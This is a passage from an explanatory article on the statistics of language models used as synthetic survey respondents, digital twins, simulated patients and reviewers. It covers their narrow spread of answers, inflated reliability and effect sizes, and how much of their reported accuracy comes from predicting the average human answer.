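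Narrowing can also distort the shape of the distribution, because a five-point scale captures little detail once answers bunch together. Ahn and colleagues tested how much of the mismatch in shape this could explain. Across the questions in one large set of digital-twin studies, the skewness of the model's answers correlated at 0.40 with that of people's answers. The researchers then shifted and narrowed people's answers to match the model's mean and spread, and rounded them to the scale. The skewness of these adjusted answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the originals, so narrowing explains only part of the mismatch.

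#### The ends of the scale

Answers can't spread far if their average is close to the end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance is (mean − 1) × (5 − mean), which occurs only when everyone chooses 1 or 5. The largest possible standard deviation is therefore 2 when the mean is 3, 1.32 when it is 4.5, and zero when it is 5, as Llama's mean was for the "only" sentences.

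A low spread ratio can therefore be a side effect of a wrong average. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) measured this effect on a questionnaire where synthetic respondents scored much higher than people and their total scores had a spread ratio of 0.615. The researchers used a statistical model of people's answers to simulate raising people's scores by the same amount without changing anything else. This lowered the ratio only to 0.898, so the limit at the top of the scale explained about a quarter of the missing spread.

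They also simulated people whose answers had the same mean and standard deviation as the synthetic respondents' answers. These simulated people chose the lowest answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the synthetic respondents, so matching the mean and standard deviation didn't reproduce how often respondents gave extreme answers.

#### The right answers for the wrong people

The shuffled answers in the table get perfect scores because all these measures compare groups. Ahn and colleagues shuffled real data too, randomly giving each participant's synthetic answers to someone else in the same study. Before shuffling, the model's answers explained 4.4% of the variance in how people differed from the average. Afterward, they never explained more than 0.04%.

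### Is the average wrong, or the spread?

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) examined whether the average or the spread is the bigger problem when a model's distribution doesn't match people's. They gave 11 models the same instructions as the original participants in nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order before knowing the demand. The better models often reproduced the experiments' main findings, and Qwen 72B did so in seven of the nine. But no model came close to matching the distribution of people's decisions across the experiments.

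For Llama 70B, the researchers calculated how far the model's mean and standard deviation were from people's. In four experiments, they attribute more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance to the difference in spread. The difference in means mattered more in two, and the other three were mixed. These shares are only a rough guide, since differences in the distributions' shape also add to the distance.

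A remedy that improves the average may not improve the spread. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama to explain its reasoning before each decision, which mostly changed the average. In one inventory experiment, the average order under one payment scheme rose from 7.9 to 9.5 units, closer to what people ordered. The spread improved in only some of the experiments, and in a few the overall match with people's decisions got worse.

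Many of these experiments ran over several rounds, so the standard deviation combines differences between people with changes in each person's decisions over time. People often adjust their orders after a bad day. Llama's explanations sometimes gave the uncertain future as a reason to repeat the same decision, and simulated participants who reasoned this way tended to match people's spread less well. So some of the missing variation was change over time, which a more diverse set of personas wouldn't necessarily add.

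### What narrow answers do to later statistics

Researchers often report a treatment's effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 3.0 to 3.4, both among people and in a model's ratings. If the standard deviation is 1 for people and 0.5 for the model, the standardized effect is 0.4 for people and 0.8 for the model. Halving the standard deviation also halves the margin of error, so 100 synthetic respondents appear as informative as 400 people.

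*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found 12 standardized effects larger than 4 in models' answers at the two lowest temperatures, where the answers varied least. The largest was 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with people, was larger than 2. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), a large replication project also found that models often produce larger effects than people do, and significant effects where the original studies found none.

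Dividing by the human standard deviation is one way to avoid this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each employee's profile and measured how the model's answers moved. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial job moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, about the same as the real difference between the two groups. When they instead divided by how much the shift varied from one synthetic employee to another, the effect was 1.07. This second measure is very high when a model moves everyone's answers by nearly the same amount, even if that amount is small.

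#### The Lithuanian audit

The same audit used data from 263 employees who answered 68 questions about attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance. The 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answered as 100 of these employees, based on profiles with details such as age, role and sector. Although the models were instructed to use the full scale, the median model's spread ratio was only 0.55 on the performance questions and 0.47 on the engagement questions.

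The synthetic answers were also too consistent. Cronbach's alpha is a standard measure of whether a set of questions all seem to measure the same thing. For *k* questions, it is:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha was higher for synthetic respondents than for people in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, typically by 0.05. A researcher could conclude from this that a questionnaire is more reliable than it is.

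The narrow range of answers, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė blame, can't fully explain the models' high alpha. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* points out that alpha depends on a ratio of variances. If two questions each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, the total score has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0.67. Halving everyone's distance from the mean divides all the variances by four, so alpha doesn't change. Raising the correlation to 0.8 increases alpha to 0.89. The models' answers must have been too strongly correlated as well as too narrow.

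The audit also supports this with a test of whether two subscales are distinct enough to count as separate measures. People's answers failed the test for a third of subscale pairs, while the models' answers failed it for two thirds on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may turn a profile into one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answer related questions accordingly.

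Answers that correlate too strongly can create relationships that don't appear in people's answers. A mediation analysis tests whether one thing affects another through a third, for example whether attitudes to change affect performance by changing engagement. The researchers chose seven indirect effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero among the real employees. When they pooled the synthetic respondents from all the models, four of the seven were significant.

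There are two reasons to be cautious about that count. The pooled sample had 3,673 synthetic respondents, so it could detect much weaker effects than a sample of 263 people, although the researchers also required a minimum effect size. Pooling can also turn differences between models into apparent relationships between answers. For one of the four paths, only four of the 37 models showed the effect when analyzed individually. The median model produced two false paths out of seven, and GPT-5.4 mini produced six.

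The last test was whether a statistical model trained on synthetic data can make useful predictions about people. A regression trained on 70% of the real employees explained 28% of the variation in job performance among the rest. Regressions trained on synthetic respondents had an average R² of −0.14, which means they did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Four of the 37 language models produced training data that worked at least as well as the human data. Narrow answers may not be the main reason for the failures, since the synthetic answers also averaged about half a point too low, which could make the predictions less accurate.

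Matching people's distributions more closely didn't guarantee better predictions. Two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to people's distributions on individual questions, but regressions trained on their answers had R² values of −0.15 and −0.32. An artificial baseline drew each answer at random from people's real answers to that question, so its spread was right by design. But its answers to different questions were almost unrelated, and it was less similar overall to the human data than any of the 37 models.

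### Realistic answers and treatment effects

The same problem appears when researchers use models to predict an intervention's effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that paid for tree planting.

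Li and Ji use "statistical realism" mainly to mean a small average gap between each person's real and predicted answers, which is accuracy in the sense used so far. Across countries, this gap had a correlation of only 0.10 with the error in the predicted treatment effects. How well a model predicted answers in a country was therefore barely related to how well it predicted the effects of the interventions there.

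The language models also predicted individual answers almost as well as two conventional statistical models, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. This comparison favors the conventional models because they were trained on data from real participants in each experimental group, which already reflected the effects of the interventions. The weak correlation across countries doesn't depend on that advantage.

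Choosing a prompt by its accuracy usually worsened the estimates of an intervention's effects. Li and Ji tested prompts on participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running a new experiment. The most accurate prompt, which included real answers from similar people, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error on the tree-planting task rose from 8 to 44 percentage points.

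Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but made the relationships between answers less realistic. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and willingness to do the task was 0.11. In GPT's answers, it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt.

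The study didn't test the spread ratio, but arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. A treatment effect in scale points is the difference between two groups' averages. Narrowing each group's answers around its average doesn't change that difference, so a model with almost no spread can still predict the effect correctly. A model with the right spread in both groups can get the effect wrong if either average is off.

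A model can get an average effect right without predicting individuals' answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared digital twins with their human counterparts on classic psychology experiments. In a test of how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the standardized effect was 0.94 for the twins and 0.76 for people, but the correlation between their individual answers was only 0.003 after adjustment. In the experiment with the highest individual correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

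## How narrow are models' ratings compared with people's?

In most of the comparisons below, language models' ratings are roughly half to three quarters as spread out as people's, but the ratio varies widely by question. On some questions, every synthetic respondent gives the same answer, while on others the models' answers vary as much as people's or more.

### Digital twins and other survey respondents

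In the Columbia University project discussed earlier, the digital twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*). The difference was statistically significant for 140, even with a much stricter threshold to account for running 164 tests.

A lack of detail in the personas can't fully explain why the models' ratings are narrow. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to about 500 earlier questions, roughly 128,000 characters of text. With this detail, the twins' answers varied more than those of personas with only demographic facts, but still less than people's.

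Peng and colleagues argue that the twins stay too close to what GPT-4.1 would answer if it knew nothing about the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those GPT-4.1 gave with an empty persona, and 0.252 away from those of the people they represented. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's answers vary in many ways that no persona could predict. Suppose the default answer is the human average and a model's guesses correlate with people's answers at 0.2. The guesses that minimize squared error will then be about five times as far from people's answers as from the default.

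Ahn and colleagues calculated spread ratios for four public datasets, using predictions or models that other researchers had released.

| Dataset | People | Questions | Median spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study | 1,728 | 133 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2,057 | 49 | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | 55,751 | 556 | 0.49 |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | 4,256 | 4 | 0.99 |

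The lowest ratio came from a model trained on human answers from 170 experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested it on 40 other experiments. Training on many real answers evidently doesn't guarantee realistic variety in a model's answers to new questions.

The highest ratio comes from the original GPT-3's predictions, which Argyle and colleagues produced for their work on silicon samples. These predictions varied from person to person almost exactly as much as real voters' answers did. They were much less accurate about who differed in which direction. Once each question's average was subtracted, they correlated with people's answers at only about 0.33. That was still the highest correlation among the four datasets, with the others between about 0.14 and 0.23.

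The 0.99 could be due to GPT-3's lack of post-training or to how the election data differ from the rest. The election data cover only four questions, all about politics, where facts such as a person's party are good predictors of their other views.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* compares a wider range of models on the same questions. Eleven models played respondents from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona was about 60 words long and covered age, religion, trust in others and general outlook. For the ten models with post-training, the average spread ratio ranged from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 mini at 0.65. The one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than people's.

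GPT-4o's average of 0.58 describes hardly any of the individual questions well:

| Question | GPT-4o's spread ratio |
|---|---|
| Is it justifiable for a man to beat his wife? | 0.00 |
| How important is family in your life? | 0.03 |
| How much confidence do you have in the government? | 0.49 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.82 |
| Do men make better political leaders than women? | 1.00 |
| How much confidence do you have in religious institutions? | 1.09 |

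The ratio of 0.03 for family is less alarming than it looks because about 90% of people gave the same answer, which left little variety to reproduce. A low ratio is a bigger problem on questions where people disagree.

The ratio also varies by country. For one version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model that the study tuned further on World Values Survey answers, it was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. A researcher using this version to study Nigerians would see almost no disagreement among them.

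### Patients who all have every symptom

Models' ratings can be even narrower when the persona is short. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models as simulated psychiatric patients, which some developers use to train counselors and test AI therapists. The main questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The models got a one-line description of how severe the patient's depression was and filled in the questionnaire 50 times for each version of the prompt.

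The models' answers to a single question had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. The maximum for four options is 2 bits. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. An 80–20 split gives about 0.72 bits, which is close to the average for the most varied model.

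Those figures come from repeating nearly identical prompts, which isn't a fair substitute for asking different people. But the researchers also had the models answer once as each of 400 different clients described in a published simulator. Depending on the model, 43% to 68% of the completed questionnaires had distinct patterns of answers, compared with 97% to 98% among real respondents.

A wrong average can't explain the difference either, because the researchers compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score. Among those with totals from 15 to 24, which indicate fairly severe depression, the answers of two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two sets of answers from the same model. Across eight questionnaires on depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other problems, people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers.

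The simulated patients differed from real ones mainly because they rarely reported being free of a symptom. Real people with severe depression might sleep normally or have no trouble concentrating, and they answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions. The models gave that answer to at most 4.5%. The simulated patients reached the same total scores by reporting nearly every symptom to a moderate degree.

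Healthy people pretending to be patients gave a much more realistic mix of symptoms than the models did, so pretending alone does not seem to explain why the models so rarely answered "not at all". In one experiment, some healthy students had to fake the psychological effects of an injury to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. The 17 models, playing a genuinely injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often.

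This limits what simulated patients can test. In interviews, simulated patients given only a severity level had almost all of the eight main symptoms. An assessment program that marked every symptom as present, regardless of the patient's answers, would have done as well on them as one that could recognize symptoms.

### Where do the answers bunch?

Some models' ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, which is how people often describe the problem, but others cluster at the most common human answer or the socially approved one. The first pattern would suggest a habit of avoiding commitment, the second would look more like good guessing, and the third would look more like an effect of training.

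#### The midpoint

In the shopping survey, models bunched at the midpoint, nearly always answering 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same bunching on moral questions. Eight models, mostly open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered as 1,144 personas built by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation and political ideology.

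In one task, models rated 131 moral dilemmas from 1 (strongly favor one side) to 5 (strongly favor the other). In one socially sensitive case, Qwen3-32B answered 3 for two very different personas. Answers for the most conservative and most liberal groups of personas also clustered at 3. Across all the dilemmas, political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers.

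Xiao and colleagues call this "persona collapse". They measure it by how many answer options a model effectively uses, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of answers each option receives. On a five-point scale, the result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if answers are spread equally across the options. For the population in the first worked example, with shares of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, it is about 3.8. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.2 on the dilemmas, and on 17 of them it gave all 1,144 personas the same answer.

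The study has no human answers to the dilemmas, so it can't show how far these results are from what people would say. It does have human answers to a personality questionnaire, on which people effectively used 3.69 options. Seven of the eight models used fewer. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model for role-playing fictional characters, effectively used the fewest, at 1.36. It answered 3 in 83.7% of cases and never answered 2 or 4.

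But CoSER-Llama-8B also gave the most varied answers of any model on the moral dilemmas, using 4.27 options. Qwen3-4B, the narrowest on the dilemmas, used a fairly normal 2.98 options on the personality questionnaire. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-playing model, used 4.49 options on that questionnaire, more than people did, although its combinations of answers were mostly unlike any real person's. A general preference for the midpoint can't explain these reversals.

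A model can also use most of the scale without producing realistic individuals. Qwen3-32B effectively used 3.23 options on the personality questionnaire, not far below the human figure. Each persona had an assigned low, neutral or high level of each trait, and the model's average scores for the high and low groups were 13.7 within-group standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with the gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 that psychologists usually find between groups of people. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because people sorted by the trait itself would also be far apart. Still, a gap of 13.7 means that personas with the same trait level scored almost identically.

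#### Near the ends

In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 500 digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, running on ChatGPT-4, complete a ten-item scale measuring distrust of the health-care system. They compared the twins' answers with those of 400 people on jury duty in Philadelphia, taken from a study published in 2004. The paper describes the twins' answers as clustering "tightly around the center", but its numbers contradict that description.

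The twins' answers were narrower than the jurors' on every item. Dividing the twins' published standard deviations by the jurors' gives ratios from 0.27 to 0.76, with a median of about 0.55. On the three narrowest items, the twins' average answers were 3.95, 4.06 and 4.10 out of 5, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so nearly all of them must have answered 4 on each. The twins avoided the most extreme answers on most items, but as a group they leaned more clearly to one side than the jurors did. Across all items, their averages were typically 0.9 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.4 for the jurors.

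The twins didn't always lean the same way as the jurors. On the statement that the health-care system puts "my medical needs above all other considerations", the jurors leaned towards disagreeing, with an average agreement of 2.7 out of 5, while the twins averaged 3.9. A tendency to speak favorably of institutions would explain this better than a preference for the midpoint or a good guess at the most common human answer. But the two samples are twenty years apart and differ somewhat in education, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in opinion.

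The Columbia study, which compared twins with the people they were matched to, supports the idea of a favorable tilt. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. This also makes their answers cluster, since people who don't know the correct answer give different wrong ones.

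When models simulate depressed patients, their answers cluster around a level that depends on the stated severity. If a model gave every symptom the level matching that severity, a mildly depressed patient would answer 1 throughout, a moderately depressed one 2 and a severely depressed one 3. This pattern matched the models' most likely answer for 63% to 85% of the questions.

#### "Never justifiable"

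The most extreme example is the World Values Survey question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o and the Tulu model with extra training on the survey both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked.

Many people did not answer 1. The average answer was 2.23 in Nigeria, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 3.44 in Kenya, where the standard deviation was 2.95. A researcher relying on either model would conclude that nobody in Kenya finds wife-beating even slightly acceptable, which could matter a great deal to someone planning a campaign against domestic violence.

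The usual accuracy score would hardly reveal the problem. Nobody can answer below 1, so the average gap between a constant answer of 1 and people's answers is the human average minus 1. In Kenya this gap is 2.44 points on a scale with a range of 9, which gives an accuracy of 0.73. In Nigeria the accuracy is 0.86.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* attributes the result to models learning the socially desirable answer. That may be right, but we can't tell from this question, because 1 was also the most common human answer. The two models matched 79% of respondents exactly, which means that 79% of people answered 1. A model with no moral training, optimized only to match as many respondents as possible, would also have answered 1.

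GPT-4o's answers on homosexuality, also a morally charged subject, had 82% of the spread of people's answers. The personas may help explain the contrast. They described how far each person valued self-expression over economic and physical security, which correlated with people's answers at 0.42 on homosexuality but only 0.09 on wife-beating. The personas therefore gave the models more information for predicting who would accept homosexuality.

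More variety would not necessarily have been an improvement either. Qwen 3.5 9B had a spread ratio of 1.20 on the wife-beating question, which is much closer to the spread of people's ratings than a ratio of zero. But it matched only 18.5% of respondents, so most of its variation must not have corresponded to the variation among people.

### Do models bunch their grades too?

Developers and researchers also use language models to grade essays, computer programs or other models' answers, and these scores can bunch in the same way. But unlike synthetic respondents' ratings, which should reflect differences between people, grades should vary mainly with the quality of the work.

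*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) had five models review and score 1,000 papers submitted between 2021 and 2025 to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. It compared their scores with those of the conferences' human reviewers. The table shows results for the more detailed of the two main prompts. Its averages and standard deviations are calculated from the published shares of reviews giving each score from 1 to 10. The last column is the share of a model's scores that would have to change for its distribution to match the human one.

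| Reviewer | Commonest score | Average | Standard deviation | Scores that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 (28%) | 5.4 | 1.57 | – |
| OpenReviewer | 6 (30%) | 5.5 | 1.59 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 6 (32%) | 5.5 | 1.51 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 (37%) | 6.5 | 1.11 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 (44%) | 6.8 | 1.48 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 (59%) | 6.6 | 2.18 | 63% |

These standard deviations pool the scores for different papers, so they aren't directly comparable with the spread ratios above. Even so, only Gemma's scores look clearly too narrow. Qwen's scores were about as spread out as people's but much too high.

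DeepSeek had the largest standard deviation and the least realistic scores. It gave 59% of papers an 8 and 15% a 2, with few in between, whereas people gave only 1% a 2.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5 and OpenReviewer don't bunch their scores. OpenReviewer is a small model trained on real conference reviews, which probably explains why its scores resemble people's so closely. GPT-5 had no such training.

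GPT-5 also seems to have given its high and low scores to roughly the same papers as human reviewers did. Żurawicki and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Human reviewers of the same ICLR paper agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.34. Adding GPT-5's scores to theirs left alpha almost unchanged at 0.36, while adding DeepSeek's lowered it to 0.14.

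How tightly the scores bunched depended heavily on the prompt. With a more concise prompt, DeepSeek's second peak disappeared and 93% of papers got an 8, which cut the standard deviation from 2.18 to about 0.26. Qwen gave 88% of papers an 8 or a 9. Only GPT-5's scores for the same papers agreed well across the two prompts, with an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. Alpha was close to zero or negative for all the other models, including OpenReviewer. OpenReviewer's scores had the most human-like distribution, but the score it gave a particular paper depended largely on the prompt's wording.

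The reviewers also rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 5, and here even GPT-5's ratings varied little. With the detailed prompt, it answered 4 for 97% of papers, and DeepSeek did so for 99%. People answered 4 for 46%, 3 for 33%, 5 for 12% and 2 for most of the rest. The standard deviation of GPT-5's confidence ratings was only about a fifth of people's, even though its scores for the same papers were almost as varied as theirs.

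The difference may come from what each rating depends on. The papers varied in quality, and GPT-5 could detect that from the text. Confidence depends partly on how well a reviewer knows the subject. That knowledge varies among human reviewers, but the same model with the same knowledge reviewed every paper.

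## How much of the reported accuracy comes from predicting the average answer?

In the studies that allow a check, most of the reported accuracy comes from predicting the average answer. One way to check is to remove the personal information from a model's prompt and see how far its accuracy falls. Another is to predict the average human answer for everyone and see whether the model is any more accurate than that.

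### Five hundred answers or none

Peng and colleagues took the first approach in the Columbia study, running 19 new experiments and surveys on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, misinformation and online privacy. The 1,784 participants came from the Twin-2K-500 panel and each took part in seven or eight of the studies on average. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning they recorded what they would measure before collecting any answers. Many of the tasks were new, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

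Each participant's digital twin then answered the same questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given a persona made up of about 500 of the participant's earlier answers, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 only the demographic facts, or no information about the person.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Person-level correlation |
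|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119 on accuracy, and GPT-4.1 with an empty persona beats random answers by 0.105. So about 88% of the twins' advantage requires no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between using 14 facts and using 500 answers is too small to distinguish from chance.

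The correlation more than doubles, from 0.080 with the empty persona to 0.197 with the full one. In some of the studies, participants saw different versions of a question, and GPT-4.1's answers changed with the version. This explains the 0.080 without any knowledge of individuals, and it probably explains some of the 0.197 too. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of this size to the one between height and intelligence.

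The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. According to the journal's press release, on the Scimex page *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins are only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

#### Why accuracy barely moves

A low correlation can't improve accuracy much, even for a model that makes the best possible use of it. For bell-shaped answers with the right average and the ideal spread, the average gap is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the person-level correlation. That factor is 0.989 at a correlation of 0.145 and 0.980 at 0.197. The higher correlation therefore shrinks the average gap by about 1%, which would add about 0.002 to the accuracy of the demographic twins. Peng and colleagues found a difference of 0.002. The match is partly luck, because the twins' averages and spreads weren't ideal, but we should expect a gain of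 only about that size.

The formula also helps explain the result for participants' ratings of how much they felt a lack of control, the outcome where accuracy and correlation differed most. The full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907, which Peng and colleagues call "virtually unchanged". But the average gap fell from 0.108 of the scale to 0.093, a drop of 14%, and the formula predicts a drop of about 16%. The twins therefore gained nearly as much accuracy as such a correlation can provide. The gain looks negligible because an accuracy of zero would mean missing by the whole length of the scale every time. The demographic twins were already within about a tenth of the scale on average, so they had little room to improve.

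Peng and colleagues got similar results when they tried several temperatures and other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. The best combination was GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full persona did about as well.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Peng and colleagues see this as a bias in whom the model represents well. The result for political moderates may have a simpler explanation, because a model whose predictions stay near the average will be most accurate for people whose answers are near the average. Scoring the item-mean baseline separately for moderates and for people with stronger views would help distinguish the two explanations.

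### Taking an answer apart

Ahn and colleagues used the second approach and broke people's answers into parts to find out which ones the models predict. Suppose people's average agreement with "I enjoy cooking" is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ana answers 5, and when asked again four weeks later she answers 4. Her two answers might break down like this:

| | Item mean | Ana's general tendency | Ana's view of cooking | Noise | Answer |
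|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 3 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.5 | 5 |
| Four weeks later | 3 | +0.2 | +1.3 | −0.5 | 4 |

The item mean is the same for everybody. The rest of Ana's answer is her deviation from that mean, which was +2 the first time and +1 the second. Part of the deviation is stable and part is noise. The stable part combines her tendency to give higher answers than other people on most questions with her lasting view about cooking. Two answers from one person aren't enough to separate these parts, but repeated answers from thousands of people can show how much each contributes to the overall variation.

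#### The item mean

The first split needs only one answer per person. Ahn and colleagues built an item-mean baseline by dividing participants into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so no one's own answer contributed to their prediction. They compared this baseline with the models' answers in four datasets.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations the model explained |
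|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy scores are out of 100. They are calculated differently across datasets, so they are comparable only within a row. The baseline scores higher in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

The last column is the squared correlation between people's deviations from the item mean and the model's. This measure is generous because it ignores the size of the predicted deviations. A model that predicted every person's deviation in the right direction but at half its actual size would score 100%.

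The models are less accurate than the baseline for two reasons. Their averages are off, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale in the Columbia study. Their answers also vary too much given how weakly they correlate with individuals' actual answers, even though they vary less than people's answers do. In the Columbia study, the twins' median spread ratio was 0.63 and the correlation was about 0.2. By the formula given earlier, a model with those values would have a squared error about 14% larger than the constant's, even if its averages were perfect.

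The baseline uses other people's answers to the question it predicts, information that no model had. A company that hasn't run a survey can't calculate the baseline, so guessing the average isn't a practical alternative to a language model. Still, these results mean that an accuracy of 75 is no evidence that a model can tell people apart.

#### Stable differences and noise

If people answered at random around the average, nobody could predict their deviations, and the low figures in the last column wouldn't count against the models. Twin-2K-500 provides a test of this because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions, none of which were in the twins' personas.

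The calculation assumes that each deviation is a stable part plus noise, and that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other. Only the stable part can then make the two answers correlate, so their correlation equals the stable share of the variance. The correlation was 0.612, so about 61% of the variance in deviations was stable and 39% was noise.

Any predictor could therefore explain at most 61.2%. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum. Some of the stability may come from participants remembering their first answers, which would lower the realistic maximum for a model. But the maximum would have to fall by more than 90% before the twins came close to it.

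#### General tendencies and particular views

The last split divides the stable part into a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people and lasting views on particular questions, like Ana's on cooking. The general tendency accounted for only 6.4% of the variance in deviations, while the particular views accounted for 54.8%. The twins captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the particular views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the particular views.

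The twins captured about a quarter of participants' particular views on the ten questions about support for various policies, but about 1% on 29 questions outside that task, although people's views there were almost as stable. A persona that includes someone's party and ideology helps a lot in predicting their views on policy and much less in predicting most other things. But in the Columbia study, correlations were lower than average on political outcomes.

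The personas contained more useful information than the language models extracted from them. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a conventional statistical model, on the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the Columbia study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' answers, which show how each background fact relates to each question. Even so, the 15.4% it explained in Twin-2K-500 was only a quarter of the stable variance.

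This measure also shows a benefit of personal detail that accuracy does not. In the Columbia study, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full persona. Compared with demographics, the 500 answers doubled what the model could explain about individuals, but from a very low level.

### "Nearly 90% as consistent as people themselves"

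Earlier results for digital twins looked much better. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, introduced the Twin-2K-500 dataset and tested twins on questions that participants had answered twice. The twins were about 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. Dividing by people's own consistency seems fair, since a twin shouldn't have to predict a person's answer better than that person's previous answer does.

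Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test and added the item-mean baseline:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answer | 81.6 | 100% |
| Item-mean baseline | 75.6 | 92.6% |
| Digital twin | 72.7 | 89.0% |

A baseline that gives everyone the same answer is 93% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. Only the 6.1-point gap between the two can come from knowing the individual, and the twins scored 2.9 points below the baseline. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and people's own earlier answers are 100, the twins score about −48.

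So the two studies don't contradict each other, although one sounds encouraging and the other discouraging, because they used different measures. Toubia and colleagues used a score that rewards predictions near the average. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations within each question, and predicting the same answer for everyone can't improve those.

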